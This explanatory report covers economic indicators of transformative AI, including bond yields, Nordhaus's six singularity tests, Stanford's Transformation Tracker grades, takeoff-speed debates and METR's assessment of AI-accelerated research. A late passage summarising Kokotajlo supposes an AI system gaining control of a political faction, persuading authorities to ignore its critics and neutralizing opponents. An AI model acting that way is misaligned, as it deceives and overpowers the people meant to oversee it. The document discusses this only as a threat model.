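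Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains from AI and open models to spread them. However, the difference may not be robust. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, yields still fell around good news, though the result was less significant.

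Chow and colleagues accept that there are exceptions. The June 2026 version of their paper, according to Andrews and Farboodi, again finds that countries with higher expected growth have higher medium-term real rates, but its appendix lists models in which AI could raise expected growth without raising rates. In one, people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, so growth that makes everyone richer gives nobody a reason to save less. In another, AI keeps creating new goods, so even people who expect to be rich have a reason to save, for example for an expensive treatment for aging that they expect in twenty years.

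Even models by the same author can differ on whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that it would raise them substantially. In that model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labor it controls.

The interpretation of the event study has changed too. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) presented the first version and answered its title question "No". The 2026 version of the study concludes that investors take the possibility seriously, because yields would not otherwise move around the time of these releases. The later conclusion is better supported because it doesn't depend on which theory is right.

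### Deficits, the Federal Reserve and borrowing for data centers

Real yields have risen considerably since the pandemic, but AI may explain little of the increase. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the long-run real rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, largely before AI companies began releasing new models every few weeks.

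Government borrowing is an obvious possible cause of the rise in the long-run rate, because a government that borrows more competes with other borrowers for the same savings. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projection of federal debt rose by about 20 percent of GDP over the period. But only about a fifth of the rise in the long-run rate came in the days around 52 pieces of budget news.

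Monetary policy also affects real yields. Halperin attributes much of the increase since the pandemic to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation. Fed officials disagree about what AI implies for interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and in 2025 he modestly raised his own estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. If investors expect policy to follow Warsh's view, good news about AI could lower yields for years ahead without changing anyone's growth forecast. This would not explain the past increase, since the long-run estimates fell by a total of 0.23 points around Fed meetings.

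Investors may absorb news gradually instead of on the day it arrives, in which case all of these comparisons would miss part of its effect. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in real rates a puzzle. Because real rates have risen in many countries, they suggest looking at global causes, such as trade barriers and geopolitical tension.

AI companies' own borrowing can also push up interest rates. Halperin noted that Meta had sold about $27 billion of bonds in a single deal, and that such borrowing was probably already raising rates. That increase would be an effect of AI but not a forecast of transformative AI, because companies can borrow heavily to build data centers that turn out to be only moderately useful or a waste of money.

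### What a break in interest rates would still show

If transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates, low rates are much weaker evidence that investors don't expect it. A sharp rise would still be evidence that they do. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that investors expect transformative AI. The table shows how the evidence would change that probability if rates have a 5 percent chance of rising sharply for other reasons.

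| Chance of a sharp rise if investors expect transformative AI | Probability after no sharp rise | Probability after a sharp rise |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as the standard theory suggests | 1% | 83% |
| 50%, if the newer theories may be right | 12% | 71% |

The 5 percent figure is optimistic unless the analyst can rule out deficits, inflation policy and fear of default as explanations. A formal break test would not rule them out, and it is prone to false alarms because real yields wander. The size of the change would help, because a thirty-year real yield of 8 or 10 percent would be far outside modern American experience. Even then, the yield alone wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

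A fall in real yields is harder to interpret because recessions and financial panics also cause it. The return on capital could help distinguish these causes from transformative AI. In a recession, companies' profits usually fall along with safe interest rates. In Maresca's 2026 model, safe rates fall while growth accelerates and the expected return on shares rises far above the return on safe bonds. The net return to capital also rises in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. A fall in real yields would therefore be better evidence of transformative AI if output were accelerating and returns on capital were rising.

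## Nordhaus's six tests and Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Real yields, the labor share and productivity growth are each ambiguous alone, so economists have tried reading them together. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, proposed six tests of whether growth was about to accelerate sharply, and concluded that it was not. Researchers at Stanford now build on those tests in the Transformation Tracker, a monthly project that grades twelve American indicators. In July 2026 they graded two of the twelve as strong evidence of transformation, but both grades reflect upward trends that began long before generative AI.

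### A model in which growth has no limit

The word "singularity" comes from computer scientists who expect machines to become far more intelligent than people. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned it into the economic hypothesis that progress in computing and AI will eventually make growth accelerate sharply. The January 2017 revision, Nordhaus (2017), sets the threshold at 20 percent annual growth. The final article came out in 2021. In its introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he adds that the tests can give early warning.

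Fast progress in computing is not enough to produce a singularity. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but growth in the wider economy did not accelerate. Production also needs labor, energy and materials, and consumers need other goods, such as food. In Nordhaus's model, a singularity depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs and goods.

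The model has two inputs, labor (L) and information capital (K). Technology improves only the capital, so A, the effective work that each machine does, grows at a constant rate h. Under competition,

growth of output = capital share × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − capital share) × growth of L

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, capital's share of income falls toward zero as machines improve, and output per person eventually stops growing. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. With a capital share of 40 percent, a fixed workforce and h at 10 percent, that rate is 6.7 percent a year.

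If the elasticity is above 1, the capital share rises toward 100 percent and output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK. People save and invest a fraction i of output, so the capital stock grows at the rate i × Y/K, which equals i × c × A. Therefore

growth of output = h + i × c × A

Growth keeps rising because A does. Suppose A grows 10 percent a year, people save 20 percent of output, and a machine's yearly output is initially worth 30 percent of its cost. Saving then adds 6 percentage points (20 percent of 30 percent) to the 10 percent growth in A, so output grows 16 percent a year. After ten years, each machine produces 2.6 times as much and growth is 26 percent. After twenty years, growth is 50 percent. In the simple model Y = AK + BL, A was constant and growth leveled off.

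The transition to that state can be slow. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed workforce, h at 10 percent and an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to exceed 200 percent a year. Wages also rise rapidly, although labor's share of income falls toward zero.

That result depends on assuming all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers an economy where information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers. Skilled workers grow rich in this economy, but the unskilled wage falls in step with the price of machines, as happened to the "lightning calculators" who added columns of figures for a living before mechanical calculators arrived around 1900.

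Nordhaus examined demand as well as production. If consumers shifted their spending toward goods whose prices were falling fast, the fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. The 2015 draft counted this as a second route to a singularity. The 2017 revision corrects that, because growth could rise no higher than productivity growth in the fastest-improving industry. The evidence is against even this weaker effect. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those with falling prices tended to lose share, which has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

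### The tests and their results

Nordhaus applied the six tests of the production model to American data.

| Test | Data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | Nonfarm business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Nonfarm business and whole economy, 1948–2015 | Positive | About 2100 |
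| Capital is rising faster and faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Private fixed assets since 1960 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Mismeasured gains appear as faster TFP growth outside IT industries | Industry data through 2014 | Negative | None |

The elasticity matters most in the theory and is the hardest of the six to measure. Nordhaus compared changes in capital's share of income with changes in the amount of capital per unit of labor. His estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08, assuming technology favored neither input. It falls to 0.66 if the equation allows for a steady bias in technology, because that bias then accounts for part of the rise in capital's share. The estimates for information-processing equipment are no more conclusive, at 1.57 for 1929 to 2015 but 0.71 for 2000 to 2015.

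The productivity result was clearer. TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus acknowledges that a positive result would have been weak evidence, since productivity growth can rise for many reasons.

The sixth test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was roughly as good as a separate camera selling for $100 to $200, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for the quality of phones. Nordhaus answers that businesses buy 77 percent of IT goods and services. If those purchases are better than the statistics show, the buyers produce more with the same measured inputs, and TFP grows faster in industries that buy IT, such as airlines. He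 found no broad acceleration of that kind.

This check would miss only consumers' purchases, about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that the accounts understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, surely an upper bound, and mistakenly puts the error in aggregate growth at 0.025 points. The correct figure, 10 percent of 2.5 percent, is 0.25 points. That is about a fifth of the slowdown in labor productivity growth after 2005, so mismeasurement could matter more than the 2017 paper implies, though it would still not hide a singularity.

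Drafts of the paper differed in which tests they included. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two other tests, whether capital goods were rapidly becoming cheaper and whether wage growth was accelerating, neither of which pointed to a singularity.

### Extrapolating to 2100

Nordhaus could extrapolate only from the two positive tests. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The American capital share, which Nordhaus measured as all income other than workers' compensation, had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 percent in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital was only 6 or 7 percent of the capital stock, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, and at its historical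 growth rate it would not reach 80 percent within a century.

The projected date has hardly changed since. Labor's share fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, leaving 47.2 percent for everything else. If the non-labor share rises by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80 percent in 2096.

But the method assumes that nothing will speed up, so the stability of the date is not reassuring. If the capital share began to rise by 2 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2043. A straight line fitted to the years since 2000 cannot show whether that will happen. Nordhaus called projecting such trends "a primitive exercise" and noted that nobody understood why the share was rising.

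The 80 percent marker is also specific to one model. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows 15 percent a year at the start of 2030 while labor still receives 45 percent of income. An analyst who waited for a capital share of 80 percent would miss most of that acceleration.

Growth looks less steady over a longer history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. Davidson argues that for most of that time, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, which all raised output further. The link between output and population broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do people's work might restore that link, because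 higher output would again pay for more workers, in the form of machines. Almost all of Nordhaus's data come from after the link broke.

Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One argued that acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, so forty fairly stagnant years should delay the expected date of any singularity by at least 20 to 40 years. They put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at perhaps below 50 percent on economic arguments alone, but kept a meaningful probability that it comes soon. That seems fair, since the tests show that no acceleration had begun by about 2015 but don't rule out that one was near.

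### Whether capital should outgrow output

Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise as a singularity approached. The Stanford team expects it to fall eventually, because each machine would produce more and more. Much of this disagreement comes from the units.

In one example, the production function has an elasticity of 1.25 and a weight of 0.4 on capital, and effective capital, labor and output all start at 1. If the number of machines grows 5-fold and the effective work of each machine grows 20-fold while labor stays the same, effective capital grows 100-fold and output grows to (0.4 × 100^0.2 + 0.6)^5 = 10.6. The ratio of capital to output then rises more than 9-fold if capital is measured in effective units, but falls by about half if it is measured in machines.

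Nordhaus's prediction concerns capital in effective units, and the test uses official capital stocks that adjust for quality. If those adjustments are incomplete, as with the phones, the measured capital-output ratio lies between its values in effective and unadjusted units and could rise or fall. Even in effective units, the rise can't accelerate forever in this model, because the ratio approaches a ceiling as output becomes proportional to effective capital.

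*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a third answer by assuming that capital and labor are complements and that people save much more of their capital income than of their wages. Under these assumptions, the capital-output ratio settles at a stable value even as automation spreads. A negative result on Nordhaus's fourth test is therefore only weak evidence against transformation.

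The first test has a similar weakness. An elasticity above 1 is necessary in Nordhaus's model because the set of things machines can do never changes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which automation gradually takes over tasks, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent even when the tasks are complements. The spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the shift in spending toward tasks that people still do. A low estimated elasticity would not rule out decoupling in such an economy.

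### What Stanford kept, dropped and added

Nordhaus hoped that the tests would become "a running scoreboard", and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched one on June 10. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The team includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell, and the tracker's definition of transformative AI is broadly the same as theirs.

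Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It omits the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital-output ratio because the direction of the effect is ambiguous. It also omits productivity growth that the official accounts miss, since nobody publishes regular estimates, but the lab plans to add this from its own GDP-B project.

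The new indicators include output growth, labor productivity growth, the ten-year real interest rate and two measures of energy use. The team expects rapid automation to need a lot of energy even if AI becomes much more efficient. Nordhaus was less sure of this. The power needed for a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s, and he argued that the use of physical resources could in principle shrink as fast as production grew. Flat energy use would therefore be weak evidence against transformation.

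The team counts only a rise in interest rates as evidence, although some newer theories of bond prices predict a fall. Nordhaus's paper is inconsistent about the direction. In one passage, real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, but in the paper's model the return on a machine rises with A.

The most original addition is the network-adjusted private capital share. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product ends up as income for owners of capital, counting the product's maker and all of the maker's suppliers. The calculation has to be circular because industries buy from one another. Suppose that of each dollar a server maker receives, 20 cents goes to its owners, 30 cents to its workers and 50 cents to chipmakers. Of each dollar that chipmakers receive, 55 cents goes to owners, 25 cents to workers and 20 cents to server makers. Write S and C for the two network-adjusted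 shares. Then

S = 0.20 + 0.50 × C

C = 0.55 + 0.20 × S

The solution is S = 0.53 and C = 0.66. The server maker pays more to its own workers than to its owners, but slightly more than half of the money spent on a server eventually reaches capital.

A capital share of 100 percent for electronics would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. In Trammell and Korinek's edge case, where machines replace people only in making other machines, this share would rise while the national labor share stayed constant. But it is a less reliable sign of automation when profits change. If a chipmaker doubles its prices during a shortage, more of each dollar goes to its owners, even though just as many people work there.

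The team tracks this share for electronics manufacturing and also tracks the highest share in any industry. Neither has been rising. All the grades from July 1, 2026 follow.

| Indicator | Grade | The team's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
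| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively unusual |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Continues its historical rise |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
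| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D, share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continues its historical rise |
| Growth of primary energy use | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Six indicators are now graded neutral, four mild and two strong. For May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported seven neutral and three mild. The difference is the real interest rate, which moved to mild after the launch version of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* graded it neutral. The team changed the grade but not its description of the rate, which suggests that the rate had been close to the cut-off. The overall verdict was still that there was no decisive evidence of transformation.

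The three shares of equipment, software and research use current prices, so they can rise when the assets become more expensive. Carollo and colleagues found that the data-center boom had raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. If information equipment makes up 20 percent of all equipment and its price rises by a quarter, its share rises to 25/105, or almost 24 percent, without any added computing power. The equipment share was also this high in the early 2000s, after an investment boom that did not lead to explosive growth.

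### How the data become grades

The team first arranges each series so that an increase points toward transformation. It then converts each share, x, into its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)). A capital share of 40 percent becomes −0.41 and one of 80 percent becomes 1.39. Without this conversion, the simulations that follow could produce shares above 100 percent.

The team then fits a straight line to the data from the start of the sample, usually 1997, through 2019:

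indicator = a + b × time + u

The error u is autocorrelated, meaning that each error depends partly on earlier ones. If the capital share is unusually high this quarter, it will probably still be somewhat high next quarter. In a model without autocorrelation, a single long swing would count as many independent signs of change.

The fitted line is uncertain because it comes from only 23 years of data. To account for this, the team uses the model to simulate a history, fits a new line to that history, and simulates the years after 2019 from the new fit. Repeating this many times gives a range of values that the indicator might have taken without a transformation.

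The team centers these simulated values on the fitted line's 2010 value, as though the trend had stopped that year and the indicator had only fluctuated since. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with one-year averages from the simulations. A real average at or below the 20th percentile of the simulated averages counts as contradictory evidence, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence.

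For productivity growth, this procedure is faster than the break tests but less reliable. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which gives a one-year average a standard deviation of 1.15 points, and the uncertainty in the fitted line is ignored. If average growth rises from 1.5 to 3 percent and stays there, a full year of data has about a 68 percent chance of receiving at least a mild grade and a 37 percent chance of receiving a strong one. A conventional test would need 19 quarters to detect the same break with 80 percent power.

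The drawback is that a grade of mild or better has a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that such a break had occurred should raise that to 27 percent after seeing such a grade. In July, the productivity indicators had not reached even a mild grade.

### The 2010 baseline

Centering the simulations on 2010 allows an old trend to count as new evidence. Excluding taxes on production, the capital share rose by an average of 0.36 points a year between 2000 and 2022. Suppose that rise continues at the same pace and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the 2010 level. Anything more than 2.5 points above that level is then strong evidence. The trend alone would pass this mark in about 2017, so the capital share would have been graded as strong evidence in every month from 2020, when the simulations begin, even though the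 trend had not changed.

The team wants to count a continuing trend, or the retention of gains made between 2010 and 2019, as evidence in itself, and gives two reasons. A transformed economy would have a capital share near 100 percent, and a share that keeps rising is at least moving in that direction. The old trend may also be an early part of the same process, if automation has been shifting income to capital since the 1980s, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate.

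The other reason for using a flat baseline is that it prevents false alarms from indicators that were falling before 2020. Suppose the real interest rate fell by 0.15 points a year through 2019 and its fitted value for 2010 was 1.5 percent. Extending that trend to 2026 gives −0.9 percent, so an ordinary rate of 2 percent would look like a dramatic break, even though it is only half a point above the 2010 value. With a flat baseline, a series that has fallen must return to its fitted 2010 value before any further rise counts as evidence.

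Both reasons are sensible for measuring how far the economy is from transformation, but they don't help to detect a structural break, which requires a comparison with the old trend. The labor share corrected for tariffs hardly changed between early 2023 and early 2026, but it would have fallen by about another point if the old trend had continued. The capital share therefore fell relative to its trend over those three years, even though it kept the highest grade.

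An indicator already graded "strong" also cannot go any higher. If AI tripled the pace at which income shifted to capital, that indicator would still be graded "strong", as it was at launch. The same applies to the share of software and R&D in business assets. The team publishes charts of the underlying series, where a reader could see an acceleration, but the summary of grades would not show it. Grading each series against both its 2010 level and its extrapolated trend would distinguish change since 2010 from a departure from the trend.

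### Grades that chance would produce

With twelve indicators, some will get high grades by chance. If every series fluctuated around its 2010 level, each would have a 20 percent chance of being at or above the 80th percentile, so on average 2.4 of the twelve would be graded mild or strong. If the indicators were also independent, the chance of at least one strong grade would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent, and the chance of two or more strong grades would be 12 percent.

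Six indicators have mild or strong grades, well above the 2.4 expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, chance would produce six or more such grades only about 2 percent of the time. Chance should also put about 2.4 indicators in the contradictory category, but none is there. Something has moved these series upward overall since 2010.

However, the two strong grades come from series that were rising all along, so a flat baseline was never realistic for them. Without them, four of ten indicators are mild, and chance would produce at least that many about 12 percent of the time. Dropping indicators after seeing their grades is not a proper test, but it shows how much of the apparent evidence comes from old trends.

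The indicators are not independent either. Output growth is part of labor productivity growth, electricity generation uses much of the country's primary energy, and software appears in two of the asset shares. Correlation doesn't change the average of 2.4, but it makes high grades more likely to occur together. In the extreme case where the indicators form six pairs and both indicators in a pair always get the same grade, the chance of six or more high grades rises from 2 to 10 percent, while the chance of at least one strong grade falls from 46 to 26 percent.

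Monthly updates create more chances for a false alarm, as repeating any test does. One-year averages change slowly, so twelve monthly readings are far from independent. But an indicator near a cut-off can easily cross it and return, and a reader who notices only the crossings will overestimate the change.

The team seems aware of these limits. The launch page describes the indicators as consistent with explosive growth but not necessarily proof that it is coming, and explains that the team tracks so many to avoid relying too much on any single series. It does not specify how many high grades would be decisive evidence.

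### Usage, adoption and thresholds for action

The Transformation Tracker measures only economic results and leaves out leading indicators, which its team considers more speculative. Other trackers cover earlier stages. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, records how people use Claude, so it can show AI spreading into an occupation before employment or output there changes. But a conversation about a task isn't enough to tell whether the answer saved any labor.

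Surveys cover people who use other companies' models or none. Stanford's Adoption Monitor collects several of them, including polls of American workers and a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Reported use has generally risen, but some recent workplace surveys show a decline. American firms lead in adoption. Firms expect their use of every kind of AI except text generation to grow within three years, with especially large increases for robots and autonomous vehicles. The expected growth in robots and vehicles matters for transformative AI because language models alone can't do physical work. But the surveys don't distinguish a firm that uses AI once a week from one that has reorganized around it.

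In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a note with a broader set of indicators and a data file that other researchers can extend. The indicators start with AI's capabilities and costs, on the reasoning that a technology can't transform the economy until it can do useful work. The note describes an economy reorganizing around AI, with real effects in certain areas but only limited signs in aggregate output and employment. Stanford's Canaries Dashboard and the Yale Budget Lab's tracker follow employment.

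A tracker would be more useful as a warning system if people decided in advance what to do at each reading. Stanford's team set percentile cut-offs for its grades but didn't tie any grade to an action, and its Adoption Monitor and Canaries Dashboard don't assign grades. Nordhaus wrote that if the "euthanasia of the laboring classes" came, it would first "flash warning signals" and leave people time to think about how to organize society, but his paper doesn't propose a level at which governments should begin doing so.

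The current grades show how hard it would be to write such a rule. A government that had promised to act once two indicators were strong would have had to act on the day the tracker was launched. It could instead wait for strong grades on two particular indicators with no long-standing upward trend, such as labor productivity growth and the capital share for electronics. If the two were independent, they would give a false alarm in only one reading in 400. But if each had a 37 percent chance of a strong grade after a real break, as in the productivity example, both would be strong only about one time in seven.

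## Which indicators would move first, and how early

If AI transforms the American economy, investment should rise first, then hiring should weaken in the jobs AI can do, and productivity and GDP growth should pick up last. So far, investment has soared and employment of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, though economists dispute why. Productivity and GDP growth remain within their usual range. That pattern fits both the early stages of a transformation and a technology that never has a large effect. Some AI researchers think growth might not pick up until it is too late to act.

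### The expected order

Asset prices can move first because investors trade on what they expect. But theory doesn't settle which direction they would move. Treasury yields have fallen around the release of new AI models, although the standard theory predicts a rise.

Investment also comes early, since companies must buy chips and build data centers before anyone can use them. Net American imports of large computers have grown about ninefold since 2023. Revenue shows whether customers want what the data centers produce. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

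Electricity use rises once the data centers are running, so it should lag behind chip purchases. Electricity data help distinguish working servers from idle ones, but they don't show whether the computation is valuable.

Hiring can change before a firm has reorganized around AI, because leaving a vacancy unfilled requires no retraining or new software. The payroll data support this, though the cause is disputed, as described earlier. Studies of total employment have found no clear effect, but they could have missed one. In *How Much Labour Displacement*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how much job loss such results rule out. American workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and they reported that each hour of use saved them about 0.36 hours. If employers had turned all of that saved time into job cuts, the response of employment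 to AI use would be 0.36 on Meng and Chen's scale. Their upper limit from the monthly household survey is 0.39, so the survey can't exclude the possibility that every hour saved has eliminated an hour of employment. Meng and Chen made some of their technical choices after seeing the results, so the margin between 0.36 and 0.39 means little, but the survey is clearly too imprecise to be reassuring.

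The case for ranking industry labor shares next is theoretical. In Korinek and colleagues' model, automation shifts income from wages to capital even when it saves little money, so an industry's labor share could fall well before its productivity rose much. Nobody has yet found this in the data, and the Stanford tracker shows no such shift in electronics manufacturing.

Labor productivity should move before TFP, which excludes the gains from new equipment. GDP growth may respond later still, since it equals labor productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. If AI added 2 percentage points to productivity growth and took 2 points off the growth of hours, GDP growth wouldn't change.

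The evidence for these last steps comes mainly from one episode, the computer boom, when labor productivity sped up before TFP did, so it is weak support for a general rule. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), cites research showing that investment in information technology took about ten years to appear in industries' productivity statistics. GDP could also move early if building data centers employs many people and uses equipment made in the United States.

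### From first movement to first warning

An indicator that moves early can still give a late warning if the statistics are slow or noisy. In the table below, the detection lags for young workers and labor productivity come from past experience. The others are rough judgments for a moderate change, such as a 1.5-point rise in growth. A much larger change would show up sooner.

| Indicator, in expected order | Publication delay | Size of revisions | Likely detection lag | Present reading | Basis for its place |
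|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real yields | None | None | Weeks, but the direction is unclear | High, not decisively unusual | Theory, disputed |
| AI investment (net imports of large computers) | Over a month | Small beside the recent change | Months | $450 billion a year | Evidence |
| Electricity generation | About two months | Small | One to two years | Growth slightly above average | Mostly theory |
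| Young workers in exposed jobs | One to two months | Changes of method matter more | One to two years | 19% shortfall | Evidence, cause disputed |
| Industry labor shares | Up to 16 months | 0.4 points for the national share in early 2026 | Several years | No fall visible in electronics | Theory |
| Labor productivity | Weeks | About 0.9 points for a quarter | About two years | Up 2.4% over the year | Evidence from the 1990s |
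| TFP | Months | At least as large as for labor productivity | Over two years | Up 0.7% a year since 2023 | Evidence from the 1990s |
| GDP growth | About a month | 0.9 points in the latest quarter | Two years or more | 4.3% annual rate, latest quarter | Theory |

Publication delays can reverse the order in which changes show up in the data. If AI began to lower an industry's labor share in January 2027, the annual figure for 2027 might not appear until about April 2029. By then the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have published eight quarters of productivity data, starting with the first quarter of 2027.

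### Whether growth would rise before AI became transformative

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of gradual takeoff that economic data could confirm. Under this definition, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling, at 9 percent a year, before the first two-year doubling.

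Christiano argued that inferior versions of a technology usually come first. Before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, someone should have built AI that can raise growth to perhaps 50 percent, and companies would have reason to use it as soon as it was profitable. He thought the gap between the two would probably last years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

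If Christiano is right, ordinary statistics would give a usable warning, because any break test would soon detect growth of 19 percent a year. But steady progress in AI doesn't guarantee a four-year doubling. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI-driven part can grow quickly for years while it is too small to affect total output noticeably, then come to dominate it almost at once.

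The table shows how much depends on the pace, assuming AI starts at 0.5 percent of output and the rest of the economy grows 2 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI's output | Growth of total output in successive years, % | Time until the first one-year doubling begins | Does a four-year doubling come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3, 5, 10, 24, 56, 106 | 4.9 years | Yes |
| 4.7-fold | 4, 10, 38, 123 | 2.8 years | No |
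| 10-fold | 7, 44, 294 | 1.4 years | No |

The dividing line is growth of about 3.1-fold a year, and Todd's figures for AI companies' revenue are all above it. The calculation shows that Christiano's prediction could fail without any sudden leap in the technology. It isn't a forecast, because revenue is not the same as output, part of what AI produces would replace other production, and shortages of chips and power would slow growth long before AI outgrew the rest of the economy.

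Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does expect a leap in AI's abilities, because he thinks small changes in design can have enormous effects, as the modest differences between chimpanzee and human brains did. He also expects weaker AI to add little to GDP, because regulation would keep it out of large industries such as housing and medicine. He doubts that companies would make the change gradual by investing early. In 2021 he pointed out that stock markets had fallen sharply over the troubles of the Chinese property developer Evergrande, weeks after he had been reading about them. If heavily traded markets don't adjust smoothly to public news, he argued, there is little reason to expect companies to prepare smoothly for an unfamiliar technology.

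Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth may accelerate too late to serve as a warning, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth and the point of no return may depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. Before AI can accelerate the whole economy, it must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies must design products, build factories and displace established rivals. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain control of a political faction. An AI system might not even need a faction if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the people warning about it.

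Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't speed up much until about 1850. The comparison is loose, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, and sailing ships were not an early form of the steam engine. But it shows that the balance of power can change permanently without a visible change in world output growth.

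Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. He describes one case where Christiano's definition would be satisfied but wouldn't help. In this case, an AI system as capable as a person costs $10,000 an hour, too much to transform the economy quickly, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents. People lose control first, and output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

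Christiano and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about what a warning is for than about economics. An official planning for unemployment could use a four-year doubling as a warning, but someone trying to prevent a loss of control would need to watch AI's abilities directly.

### Faster research inside AI companies

The first detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They reviewed Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

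*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

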